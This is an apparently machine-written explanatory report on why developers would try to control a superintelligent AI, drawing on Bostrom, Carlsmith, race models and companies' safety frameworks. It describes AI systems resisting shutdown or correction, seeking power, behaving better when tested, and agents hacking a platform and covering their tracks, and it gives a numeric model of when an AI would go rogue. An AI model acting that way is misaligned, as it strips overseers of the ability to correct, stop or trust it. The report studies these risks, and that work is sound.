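# Why AI developers would be expected to try to control a superintelligent system, and how the attempt could fail

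## What would it mean to control a system more capable than its makers?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and planning. No existing system is one, though some already outdo leading specialists in particular fields. A system's developer is the company, state project or other body that builds and trains it and decides how to use it. Many writers on advanced AI assume that the developer of a superintelligence would try to control it. To judge whether they are right, and whether the attempt could succeed, we first need to know what it would mean to control a system that is better than its controllers at almost everything.

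In this report, people control an AI system when they can set and change what it works toward, limit what it does, and stop it. Alignment is a separate property. An aligned system has aims that fit what its developers, or people in general, want, whether or not anyone could compel it to behave. A system has "aims" if it chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, whether or not it is conscious. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system and the people who oversee it, and most disagreements about control are about what happens as that gap widens.

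### Turing, Wiener and Good

People have worried about losing control of machines for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. In a 1951 lecture titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". In a BBC talk the same year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought humans would still feel humbled as a species.

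Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act so quickly and irrevocably that its users cannot intervene before it finishes. In that case, he argued, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

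I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a hopeful case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because it makes human control depend on the machine's willingness to explain how to control it.

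### Three cases that pull control and alignment apart

A system could be aligned without anyone controlling it. It might run the power grids, the laboratories and much of the government, and do what people would want on reflection, though nobody could switch it off. People might even choose this through a handover, a deliberate transfer of decisions to AI systems. Their safety would then depend entirely on the system's aims being right and staying right, because nobody could correct a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), places this at one extreme of a spectrum, where people trust a system with almost any options and any amount of power. Carlsmith notes that we don't require each other to be this trustworthy, which is fortunate because hardly anyone would be.

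The other extreme is a hostile system that would seize power if it could, but cannot because it is confined to an isolated machine. People then have control without alignment, and must stay safe however bad the system's motives are. The developer could leave the system locked up if nobody needed it for anything. But to get useful work out of it, the developer must give it some way to affect the world, and the system could also use that access for its own purposes.

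The third case is an obedient system in the service of the wrong people. A ruler might use it to watch and subdue a population, or a firm might use it to make money by shifting costs onto everyone else. The system does exactly what its operator wants, and the operator can stop it at any time, so a claim of human control should specify which humans have it. The economist Anton Korinek and a co-author distinguish direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on wider groups, including harms to people who had no say in its use. Better engineering helps mainly with direct alignment, while social alignment calls for governance because it involves conflicts between people.

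Most arrangements that work among people fall between the extremes. In Carlsmith's example, societies limit crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### What being in control requires

Writers on AI often discuss losing control without defining control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose a general definition, in which being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. A person who happens to win the lottery was therefore not in control of winning. They add that the outcome must not be inevitable, so nobody is in control of the sunrise.

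This definition concerns people's command of their own affairs, and control over a machine is only one possible means to that. People might therefore keep control of the things they care about, such as a supply of food or a working court, without directly controlling every AI system. They might also lose that control without any AI system gaining it, for example if courts received more AI-generated fake evidence than they could handle.

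Chin and colleagues derive four requirements and illustrate them with examples that include an office manager who wants a building kept within two degrees of 20 °C and a delivery company with a fleet of drivers.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** When bad weather closes a road, the delivery company must be able to drop the plan for that route and choose another means of transport, or a later date. Someone who can set a goal once and never revise it loses control as soon as circumstances change.
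2. **A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.** The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. Then it measures again. To choose well, the part that decides needs a good enough model of whatever it is trying to influence.
3. **Enough capacity to meet disturbances**, a principle cyberneticians know as the law of requisite variety. A heater that copes with a mild autumn may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however strong the heater. The capacity must also be available in practice: a powerful heater that its owner has set never to run at full power counts only for what it will actually do.
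4. **Aligned parts.** The company's drivers have goals of their own. A driver's wish to learn the guitar does not matter to the firm if he practises after work, but his wish to get home early might. The firm cannot rewrite his goals, so it shapes them from outside with rules and bonuses.

If the developer is in the company's position and a superintelligence is in the driver's, the capability gap makes each requirement harder to meet. Oversight means checking what a system does or produces in time to correct or block it. It applies the loop of sensing, deciding and acting to an AI system. The developer has to see what the system is doing, which may be work that no person could have done. The developer also has to predict how the system will respond to an intervention, and to intervene before the damage is complete, which was Wiener's difficulty. The disturbances may now come from the system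 itself, which, unlike the weather, can devise new ways to disrupt control.

Alignment can make up for some of this. For example, a company doesn't need to supervise the gear changes of a driver who wants to arrive on time. But Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off. Rules that keep part of a system in line tend to reduce what that part can do, while freedom to handle the unexpected gives it new ways to diverge from the goals of the whole. They conclude that control comes in degrees and at different levels, and is never absolute. A shepherd with a dog, for instance, can move a flock without governing each sheep.

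### Two agency problems, and two families of methods

Economists call a similar predicament the principal-agent problem. John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates it with a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The agent wants the fee and will never have to live there, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at. Diverging interests and hidden information give the agent a reason and an opportunity to do less than the buyer would like.

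In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds two agency problems in any project to build a superintelligent system. The first is between the sponsors who pay for the project and the developers who carry it out. It may be troublesome, but it is familiar, and institutions already use contracts, audits and pay schemes to deal with it. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the developers and the system they make, and he regards it as unlike any earlier agency problem. One reason, given in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, is that developers cannot solve it by watching how the system behaves, since a system with hidden aims would have good cause to behave well while it was weak. Bostrom therefore holds that the solution must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent. Solving both problems would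 give the sponsor a system that does what the sponsor wants, but neither problem covers the interests of the public, who can lose out even when the system is obedient.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the comparison supports much alarm. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he objects that the large academic literature on agency doesn't support the idea that more capable agents leave their principals catastrophically worse off. In that literature, agency is hard because agents' actions are hidden and information about results is noisy. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* puts the dispute in terms of "agency rents", economists' measure of how much the principal loses to the problem. Hanson's objection works well against anyone who infers disaster from ability alone. It has less force against Bostrom's version, because economists' models usually assume that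 courts enforce the contract and that the principal can dismiss the agent, and the dispute is about whether anything like that would bind a superintelligence.

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two families. Capability control means preventing harm by limiting what the system is able or permitted to do, and it has four main methods:

- *Boxing* isolates the system, either physically or by restricting the information that flows in and out.
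- *Incentive methods* arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays, for instance by rewarding it with tokens that the developers can destroy.
- *Stunting* gives it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.
- *Tripwires* shut the project down on signs of an attempted escape, an unexpected ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing.

Motivation control means preventing harm by shaping what the system aims at. Bostrom's own term is motivation selection, and Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) goes through the four methods:

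- *Direct specification* writes the desired rules or goals into the system, in the manner of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.
- *Domesticity* gives it modest aims that it can pursue on a small scale, such as answering questions correctly.
- *Indirect normativity* gives it a procedure for working out its own standards, for instance by asking what people would have wished after long thought.
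- *Augmentation* starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human one, and raises its intelligence.

The line between the families is blurred. Danaher remarks that incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection, since they work only on a system that wants the reward. Carlsmith draws the line a little differently, between shaping a system's motivations and shaping its options, which include the rewards for behaving well. He also observes, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, that a developer cannot, by definition, hold a system below human level at important cognitive tasks and still have a superintelligence.

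### Why a capable system might resist

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good aims and could have reason to resist control. If either claim were false, none of these methods would be hard to apply.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, where a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve a trivial goal as well as a noble one. One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. There are small exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complex goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for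 long.

Bostrom argues that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a system would understand what is right and act on it. Even if moral truths exist and motivate every fully rational agent that grasps them, a system could be superb at planning yet lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp them. His thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show which aims a developer's training would actually produce, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't make any chosen aim easy to install.

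The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with so many final goals that agents with very different ends have reason to pursue them. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future can act to bring it about later if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The goal is also more likely to come about if the agent still has it later, so the agent has a reason to prevent others from altering it. Many goals also give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Danaher gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to answer questions correctly, which could need vast amounts of computing equipment to be sure of its answers.

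Each of these three reasons conflicts with one of the three parts of control. The system's survival conflicts with people's ability to stop it, protecting its goals conflicts with their ability to change them, and seeking resources conflicts with their ability to limit what it does. Developers would instead like the system to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone.

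The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes at length, finds the resulting fear far-fetched. He argues that engineers are unlikely to build a system that nobody could alter, because it would be useless even to a villain. That is probably true, but the argument from convergence doesn't depend on engineers building such a system, because any goal gives a system a reason to resist alteration. That reason can be outweighed. Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would willingly change its final goals, for example to become a partner whom others can trust to keep a bargain.

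### When a system would go rogue

Having a reason to seek power doesn't always lead to a decision to seek it. For example, most people could use ten million dollars, but few rob their employers to get it. Carlsmith thinks discussions of instrumental convergence, including his own earlier work, have often skipped the step from reason to decision, and he offers a framework for examining it.

Going rogue means seeking or keeping power in ways that the developers did not authorise and would forbid. For the kind of case that worries Carlsmith, a system must be able to make and carry out plans, consider rogue plans among them, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has little reason to capture more computers. Developers who want AI systems that can run a company or a research project are already working toward most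 of these conditions. When the conditions hold, the system goes rogue if it prefers its best rogue option to its best permitted one.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run. Her *satisfaction* is how content she is with her current job and salary. Her *ambition* is how much she wants the money if it means living on the run, and her *inhibition* is how much she minds the lying and stealing required. Her *failure aversion* is how much she dreads trying and failing, especially if the police catch her.

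One can put numbers on this, with the caution that Carlsmith does not suppose a real system would calculate so neatly. Let *p* be the chance that the rogue attempt succeeds, and write *S*, *A*, *I* and *F* for satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion, all on one arbitrary scale. Suppose for simplicity that inhibition counts only when the attempt succeeds. The system then goes rogue when

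*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

Say that an AI system values the power at 100 and dreads failure at 60. The table varies the rest.

| Situation | *p* | *I* | *S* | Value of rogue option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.50 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Permitted |
| Better odds | 0.90 | 20 | 30 | 66 | Rogue |
| Better odds, stronger inhibition | 0.90 | 65 | 30 | 25.5 | Permitted |
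| Better odds, more attractive permitted option | 0.90 | 20 | 70 | 66 | Permitted |
| Near-certain success by a less objectionable route | 0.99 | 5 | 70 | about 93 | Rogue |

With the starting values, the system stops choosing the permitted option once its chance of success passes about 64 per cent. The middle rows show that neither containment nor motives have to be perfect. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the system still chooses the permitted option if the developer has either strengthened its inhibitions or improved what that option offers it.

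The last row shows how greater capability can remove that room. A more capable system is more likely to succeed, so its dread of failure counts for less. It can also find more routes to the same end, including one that violates its inhibitions only slightly. As *p* approaches 1 and *I* approaches 0, the comparison reduces to ambition against satisfaction, and even a mild preference for power is enough. Carlsmith suggests that the confident conclusions of the classic arguments depend on assuming roughly this position, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have one if progress were very fast, but far from obvious. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist by then, some working on defences and others in the hands of competitors.

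## Why would developers be expected to try?

Carlsmith's comparison between rogue and permitted options describes a choice that the system would make. Its developer faces an earlier choice: how much money, time and capability to give up for the sake of staying in control. Many writers take for granted that the developer would give up at least some. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

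1. A developer profits only from a system that does what people ask of it.
2. A catastrophe would hurt the developer's own staff and owners.
3. The law punishes developers whose systems cause harm.
4. States want command of any technology that affects their power.
5. Every developer and every state fears what a rival or a thief would do with the system.

The conclusion that developers will try to control a superintelligence can mean that they will try something, that they will try enough, or that they ought to try. A company that gives two engineers a month to design an off-switch has tried something. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the system is to switch off, and whether the company ought to try depends on ethical questions, such as whether it should be building the system at all. The five premises concern developers' motives, so they bear most directly on the first claim. Trying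 here means committing people or money to keeping control, or restricting the product for that purpose.

### What customers pay for

Profit is the most reliable of the five motives because it requires neither foresight nor goodwill. Even a developer who dismisses all talk of catastrophe has to make a system follow instructions before many people will pay for it.

An AI product can evidently earn money even when it falls well short of what its maker wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, gives an example in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Elon Musk's company xAI set out to build a truth-seeking system. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which had been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk complained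 that Grok was too eager to please, and that changing its standing instructions had not fixed this because the problem lay deeper in the model. The company patched Grok and kept it in service.

Pleasing the customer can even work against the developer's intentions. MIRI cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues that about 76,000 AI conversations a day have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and the users may be satisfied with those conversations.

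Commercial pressure also encourages some parts of control more than others. Customers want to set a system's aims, and they notice when it ignores those aims. They are less keen on limits, since an assistant that can spend money and run programs unsupervised is more useful than one that keeps asking permission. Few can test whether a system would let people shut it down when that conflicted with its own aims, because a system with hidden aims would have reason to behave well during testing.

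*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and liable to change with each attempt to solve them. It classes making current AI systems follow instructions as tame, and steering a whole population of AI systems while they rapidly improve one another as wicked. Work on the tame problem brings in sales almost immediately, but a developer has to look years ahead to find a commercial reason to work on the wicked one.

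### Who would bear the loss

Developers would have a personal reason to try to control a superintelligence, because they could not escape a hostile one the way a factory owner can live away from the factory's pollution. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues recount in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). This motive affects only people who believe in the danger, and someone who believed in it strongly enough might decide not to build the system at all.

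Self-interest gives a developer less reason to prevent a catastrophe than the public has. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $500 billion and do $100 trillion of damage in all, and a safeguard would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The safeguard is then worth $5 billion to the company's owners and $1 trillion to everyone together. The owners would gain by paying $2 billion for it but lose by paying $20 billion, even though the world would get back fifty times that amount. Owners who also value their own lives will pay more than their shares alone would justify. But self-interest can ensure that a company tries something and still leave its efforts far short of what everyone else would choose.

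Liability law is supposed to give companies a reason to prevent harm to others by making them pay for it. But a court cannot take more from a company than the company has, and courts might no longer exist after a complete loss of control. Liability therefore deters small and medium-sized failures more than catastrophic ones.

Some legislatures have added duties that apply before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" to cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15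 days, including any loss of control that injures or kills someone. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These duties make it hard for a large developer to do nothing. But SB 53 does not set a level of control that a system must reach before its developer may train or release it. The fines are also small. For a company above New York's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a published failure probably matters more.

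### States, rivals and thieves

A state project might have no customers or shareholders, so the commercial motive would explain little of its behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another motive, which is that states guard their relative power because no authority stands above them. AI could change that power in two ways. Large numbers of capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled labour force, which would make a country's stock of AI chips a measure of its economic strength. AI systems could also help design weapons that give one state a decisive advantage. A government that wanted these advantages would have good reason to want control, because it would gain little from a system that ignored its orders.

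A rival government would be in danger even if the first state kept control of its system, because that state could use the system against it. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals may threaten to sabotage the project in either case, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that wants to control its own system would therefore not necessarily welcome controllable systems elsewhere.

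The same fear applies on a smaller scale to theft. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and a thief who copied them could run the system without the developer's restrictions. Insiders are also a threat. Amadori and colleagues describe a possible "snap coup", in which an engineer or intruder plants a hidden means of access and then turns the system against the government or whoever else is in charge. Even a chief executive with no concern for the public would want to prevent that.

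Developers respond to their fear of rivals and thieves with locks, access rules and checks on staff. Some of these measures also help control the system itself. Making the weights hard for outsiders to copy, for example, will probably make it harder for the system to send a copy of itself elsewhere. But vetting an engineer doesn't change the model's aims, so these fears give a developer a stronger reason to restrict who can command the system than to make sure it will obey commands at all.

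### What developers have promised and done

If developers have these motives, they should already be making some attempt. Their own documents show that they are, although they have done less than they promised.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent system, or to prevent it from going rogue. Its existing methods depended on human supervision, and people would not be able to reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI system that could do alignment research, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that work. To check the first such system, researchers would use automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods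 detected the misalignment.

OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It said a solution would have to include evidence that convinces other researchers.

Those four years run until July 2027, but the team lasted less than one. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of them said nobody had told the team whether 20% meant an equal amount each year or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for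 comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's public criticism by describing an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe.

OpenAI's team did try, and published the results of experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But the people at the company who most feared a catastrophe did not control its budget. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and his influence ended after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

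Several companies have since written loss of control into their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangers they will test their models for and how they will respond. Chin and colleagues collect examples. xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of risk, alongside malicious use, and measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. Google DeepMind considers models that might undermine human control. Meta concentrates on how its own ability to understand and oversee a system could fail, and lists model capabilities that would make this more likely, such as carrying out AI research autonomously or noticing a monitor and adapting to it. The South Korean internet company NAVER reviews its models whenever their performance improves greatly.

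Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company looks for new risks by trying to make its models misbehave in open-ended tests, consulting outside experts and reviewing records of incidents. The framework covers the risks that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

Such policies are better evidence of an attempt than a press release, because they assign work to particular people, and SB 53 now makes it hard for a large developer to abandon them quietly. Much of that work is looking for problems. If a test shows that a model changes its behaviour when monitored, the developer still has to find a way to control it.

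Microsoft has gone further in its public statements. In November 2025 it announced that it would pursue superintelligence but put human control ahead of maximum capability, as Albergotti reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called accelerating at all costs a "suicide mission". Microsoft AI said it wanted systems that worked within limits and tended to specialise in particular fields, not an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

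In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct with the same order of priorities. It requires Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to count any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The last rule addresses systems that do something dangerous to finish a task, since finishing it that way would count as failure. Microsoft means the 37-page draft to guide the development of models from 2027, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft ranks containing, controlling and aligning superintelligence among the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced, in a passage that appears in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

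Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and said it would then use the code to train its models. For now the code is a statement of intent. It would be stronger evidence if Microsoft released a less capable product, or delayed one, because the code required it.

The draft also touches on a possible exception to the argument. A developer who came to believe that a system had moral claims of its own might hold back from some kinds of control, and none of the five premises allows for that. Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic, in the equivalent document for its Claude models, says it is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status.

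### From a motive to a forecast

Some optimists infer from these motives that future systems will be controllable. They expect AI to improve gradually, with no single moment at which one team creates the first superintelligence and settles its aims for good. At each step, companies will have to satisfy regulators who can punish them and customers who can go elsewhere, so a company whose systems disobey will lose business to one whose systems obey. The values of a few executives would then matter much less than the market and the law. They concede that this pressure would weaken if the cost of training left only a few companies at the frontier, or if a government took over the work.

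The careful version of this argument assumes that engineers have learned how to give a system chosen aims. Customers and regulators would then plausibly do the choosing. An optimist who predicts that engineers *will* learn how must also assume that enough demand for a method will produce one in time.

MIRI argues that AI developers want to control their systems but have no reliable way to do it, because they grow the systems through automated training instead of designing them piece by piece. Shipowners were in a similar position for centuries. They wanted a reliable way to find longitude at sea, but their ships had to sail without one until someone built a good enough clock, and some of them sank. When something goes wrong with an AI system, its developers often cannot find the cause and have to patch the symptom. For example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes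 answered as if it were Musk. One of the patches told it to stop searching for the past opinions of Musk, xAI or Grok itself when a subject was controversial.

MIRI chose its cases to support its argument, and a chatbot's offensive posts are very different from a superintelligence going rogue. An optimist could even cite the Grok case as support, since the failure was public and the company responded to it. The two sides disagree about whether failures will stay visible and survivable long enough for developers to learn from them.

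Amadori and colleagues find a similar dispute about timing in their survey of expert opinion. One school expects the first actor with a superintelligence to dominate all others, which assumes that its operators can control it. Another expects humanity to lose control and probably go extinct. Both think that progress will be fast and that an unaligned superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to restrain it. They disagree about whether somebody will find a robust solution first.

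Amadori and colleagues quote a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, such systems could arrive years before interpretability is reliable, though it is only one possible aid to control.

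A developer may also stop trying too early because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. A company that thinks its system is under control sees little reason to spend more on controlling it. MIRI reports that Schoen and colleagues found that models can recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make this mistake easier to make. Suleyman's warning concerned an incident in July 2026, when, as BNN Bloomberg reports, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI failed to prevent this despite having commercial, legal and reputational reasons to do so.

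### Whether the talk serves the companies

In a December 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues more sceptically that talk of controlling superintelligence serves the companies' own interests. A company that warns that its technology may one day overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful that technology will be. OpenAI described aligning superintelligence as fundamentally a machine learning problem. If so, many of the people best qualified to solve the problem work for the companies that created it, and a government might hesitate to overrule them.

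OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team fits this reading quite well, but the conduct of some of its staff does not. Researchers can be sincerely afraid of a technology while their employer finds the fear useful. Leike, for example, publicly criticised the company when he left. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who did so. Altman said that the company had never used the clause and was changing the paperwork.

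The sceptical reading is a good reason not to judge a company's effort by its promises. But the profit motive would remain, because even a company that cared only about its share price would need a system that did what customers asked. It would try to control a superintelligence for as long as control helped it make money.

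## Would every developer try, and try hard enough?

A company that wants control can still end up with too little, because careful work takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Every developer might prefer that everyone go slowly but still hurry because it expects the others to. Some people would welcome AI systems taking over from humanity, and the leading companies plan to let AI systems do much of the work of building their own successors.

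### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

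A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the team in second place. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. To beat a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its project would succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind instead, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the second team. So it stays behind as long as

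*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if that figure is higher than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5 it can raise the safety level to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% risk. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to that team, while staying behind would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it would overtake. The winner would then be running a risk of about 60%, which the leader had tried to avoid by being more cautious.

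Every team in this model knows the exact risk of disaster and would much prefer a safe project, but the leader still accepts a risk above 50%.

### More teams and more knowledge

Leads vary from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. A weak team can win by taking risks when μ is small, but as μ grows, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1.

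| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table worse because it shrinks the leader's lead. The average lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

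Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also does harm when teams know more about where they stand. Without that knowledge, a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it can see that the result is at stake, so it cuts corners.

Both findings have exceptions. At enmity 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

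Nobody knows how to measure μ or enmity for real companies, so the percentages matter less than the directions in which they move.

### How far to trust the model

Each team in the 2013 model makes a single choice, whereas real developers work for years, watch each other's releases and can change pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about those profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, they do not race forever, because each would rather wait for safety research to catch up than risk all its future income. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending largely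 on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on information. They find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because news of a close rival has different effects in one round and in many. In a single round, it only gives a firm a reason to cut corners, but over many rounds it also lets each firm check that the other is holding back. AI companies compete over many rounds, so openness probably helps them more than the 2013 model suggests.

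Customers will pay for some kinds of control, so the race model's assumption that safety always slows developers down is also doubtful. The model applies best to precautions that buyers cannot see, such as months of extra testing before a company uses an AI system internally.

The model may also be too optimistic, since every team in it judges the danger correctly. In a real race, a team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than it would if it knew better, which makes it more likely to win. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, argues that reckless companies won't necessarily be incompetent, under the heading *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers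 had played down a flaw they knew about. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player game. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. Exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent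 had just done so, and when they were behind, but these findings need a fresh test. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so the game models the temptation to race better than the reasons for restraint.

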